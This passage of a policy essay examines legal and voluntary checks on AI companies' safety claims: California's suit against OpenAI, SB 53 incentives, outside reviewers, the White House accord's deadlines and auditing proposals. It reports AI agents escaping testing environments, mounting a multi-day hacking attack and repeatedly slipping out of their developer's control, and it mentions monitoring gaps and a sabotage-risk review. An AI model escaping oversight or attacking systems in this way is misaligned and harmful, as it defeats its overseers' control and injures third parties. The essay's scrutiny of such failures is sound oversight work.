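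Legislators had written those definitions for disasters, but the first incident was an ordinary crime, though the culprit was unusual. OpenAI disclosed the hack, but a company in the same position could have kept quiet without breaking this part of the law, at least until the victim spoke up.

### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Much of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about the hack, which it describes as an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. But Bonta also accuses the company of misleading people about its safeguards.

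He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. But he says OpenAI deliberately removed protections from these models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI learned of the break-in days later, from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations.

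OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's conduct after the hack, but it doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were true.

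The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a violation of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice. The unfair competition law also has advantages in a case about promises, because it applies to businesses of every size and to statements on any subject, and the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts many violations. Bonta is also asking the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

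The nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything, since it concerns the danger to the public. The case therefore won't test whether safety assurances are binding unless the court reaches the deception claim. Much would then depend on OpenAI's exact words. Companies can mean different things by "constant oversight", so OpenAI's logs might not settle whether the claim was true. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A company could sincerely describe this as constant oversight to a customer who assumes that engineers are doing the watching.

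A suit like this one is the most independent check now available in the United States, since OpenAI neither chose nor pays the attorney general. Access to evidence is more disputed. Bonta had already used subpoenas, and he alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many tests there were. He accuses OpenAI of withholding this kind of detail, which a judge can order the company to produce if the case goes ahead.

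Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also describes a class action over the same hack, which the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought with a law firm. It relies on a California statute against unauthorised access to computers, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape liability on the grounds that its agents acted on their own. Like the nuisance claim, this one doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack. The newspaper had seen company emails, and such emails would help anyone trying to prove that an assurance was false when the company gave it.

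### Does liability make companies exact or vague?

A company that can be punished for false statements could respond by checking its statements more carefully or by saying less. The choice should depend partly on the size of the penalty. Suppose an exact statement about safety testing is worth $5 million more to a company than a vague one, because customers trust it more. A careful company runs a 1% risk that somebody will prove the statement false, and a careless company runs a 20% risk. The expected penalty is the risk multiplied by the fine.

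| Fine for a false statement | Expected penalty, careful company | Expected penalty, careless company | Who makes the exact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $200,000 | Both |
| $100 million | $1 million | $20 million | Only the careful one |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $200 million | Neither |

With these invented numbers, any fine between $25 million and $500 million would lead the careful company to make exact claims and the careless one to make vague ones, so customers could learn something from the wording alone. With a smaller fine, the careless company would still make exact claims it can't support, and with a larger one, both companies would be vague. SB 53's maximum is in the top row, though legal costs and bad publicity would make a real case cost more than the fine alone.

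Nobody seems to have measured this for AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from American securities law, and it is mixed. Shareholders of Goldman Sachs spent more than ten years suing the bank over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first", which they said had hidden serious conflicts of interest. In 2023 an appeals court threw out their class action, largely because the statements were too generic to explain the fall in the share price. That decision gives lawyers good reason to recommend generic statements.

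Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in 2016 that, before regulators required companies to describe their business risks, those at greater risk of shareholder lawsuits wrote more detailed and readable descriptions than others and updated them more from year to year. These companies had an incentive to be specific because the law protected their forecasts if they came with meaningful warnings. SB 53's good-faith exemption doesn't reward detail in this way. It protects a reasonable vague statement as much as a reasonable exact one, and the vague one is easier to defend.

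Anthropic's IPO prospectus is a small example of how a company writes when investors can sue over any sentence. Duball quotes its warning that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". The warning is honest, and no event could prove it false.

Companies can also respond by choosing which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 came into force, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company may do this innocently, to try out ambitious rules without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But the duty to follow a published framework may then not cover the better-known promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply if Anthropic claimed to be keeping a promise it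 had broken.

xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, so at least one company softened its wording before the law could penalize it. A better test would compare the frameworks of covered and uncovered companies, clause by clause, before and after January 2026. If the legal duty makes companies vague, the covered companies' frameworks should have lost more checkable clauses. Regulators could also rule out vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain, so it matters how much detail California requires, which is still unsettled.

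### Reviewers whom the company invites

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for outside experts to review some of its risk reports. The company promised to choose reviewers who know the field, have no major conflicts of interest and have reasons to be candid. They would see the report with few or no redactions, and their review would be public. When Anthropic introduced this rule, it said none of its models were yet capable enough to require a review, but that it had started trial runs.

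METR's October 2025 assessment of a pilot report by Anthropic gives some idea of what a review might look like. The report examined whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the arguments for that conclusion. Such a review is more useful than a certificate because readers can follow the disagreement. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

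In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

Invited reviewers can see a good deal and sometimes publish unwelcome findings. But the company decides whether to invite them, and whether to invite them back. No rule stops Anthropic from releasing a model after a bad review. It would have to do so in public, which would deter it only while customers and officials read the reviews.

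### What has happened since the White House accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 exists under two names. The text is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", where, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is just his preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, accepted four commitments:

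- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team with the authority to deal with the risks it finds
- outside auditors or evaluators who assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the results

In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the purpose of the accord was to give Americans and the companies' customers confidence "that the technology works in the way that we intend", and called it a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions open.

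The president was less sure that outside checking could work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm. Duball points out that the president left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually pursues American companies for deceptive claims.

The original text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table is a judgement about what an outsider could call a breach.

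| Deadline | Promise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Having no team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Having no auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announcing nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Having no standards, however low |
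| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Not even trying |

The dates are an improvement, because most earlier pledges had none, and the companies and the government had come back to this one within ten weeks. By February, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But Stan notes that the promises set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its word by signing a contract on New Year's Eve. The board review has the weakest wording. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

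The accord also lets the company choose its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, calls this a critical gap. The text doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls being audited, or exclude its worst risks from the audit, and still keep its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from rules that demand accredited auditors, but her examples are convincing given what happened in Gujarat.

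Some of the standards that Desai wants are being developed. The American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC have announced a joint product that combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting suits AI because a certificate for one model is no guide to a model released months later, but the firm being audited still chooses and pays the auditor.

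### A standards body, embedded evaluators and state verifiers

Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a CNN report that traced these talks to an essay published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.

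FINRA, like the association behind Responsible Care, is a private organisation funded by its member firms. But federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government agency approves its rules and can overrule it. FINRA also regularly fines members or bars people from the business. An AI body with the same powers would do fairly well on the first and third questions, because a company could not choose its examiner or disregard the result. Companies could set up a body without those powers much sooner, but it would probably do no better than Responsible Care did at first.

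Other proposals would give outside evaluators more access. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to place outside evaluators inside their development process. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for such teams to have "employee-like access" so that they can verify whether a company follows its commitments. This would let them examine models that never leave the company. But evaluators who work with the developers every day for years may come to share their view of what is acceptable, and would need an employer outside the company to disagree safely.

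Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill would start oversight too late, because it requires neither records made at the time nor truly independent verification. To check whether a company ran a test before releasing a model, an evaluator needs a log that the company could not have written afterwards.

Elon Musk suggested in September that the leading companies, including three or four Chinese ones, should test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills that public auditors lack, and they would want to find faults, as the American missile inspectors did. But a company might exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or be lenient because that competitor would be testing the company's model next. Each company would also have to let its rivals study its unreleased models.

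Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't by themselves change what companies do. She wants agreed ways to measure safety, a way to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the check found. Otherwise, she warned, evaluations could end up "as a checkbox exercise".

California has gone furthest towards such duties. In November, two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations that would replace much of SB 53's reliance on trust with verification. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would write baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could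 order a company to shut a model down. The legislature would have to pass these proposals. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI.

Two related measures are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess whether AI systems are safe, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The state could strike an auditor off the register for filing false reports, but someone would first have to recheck the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.
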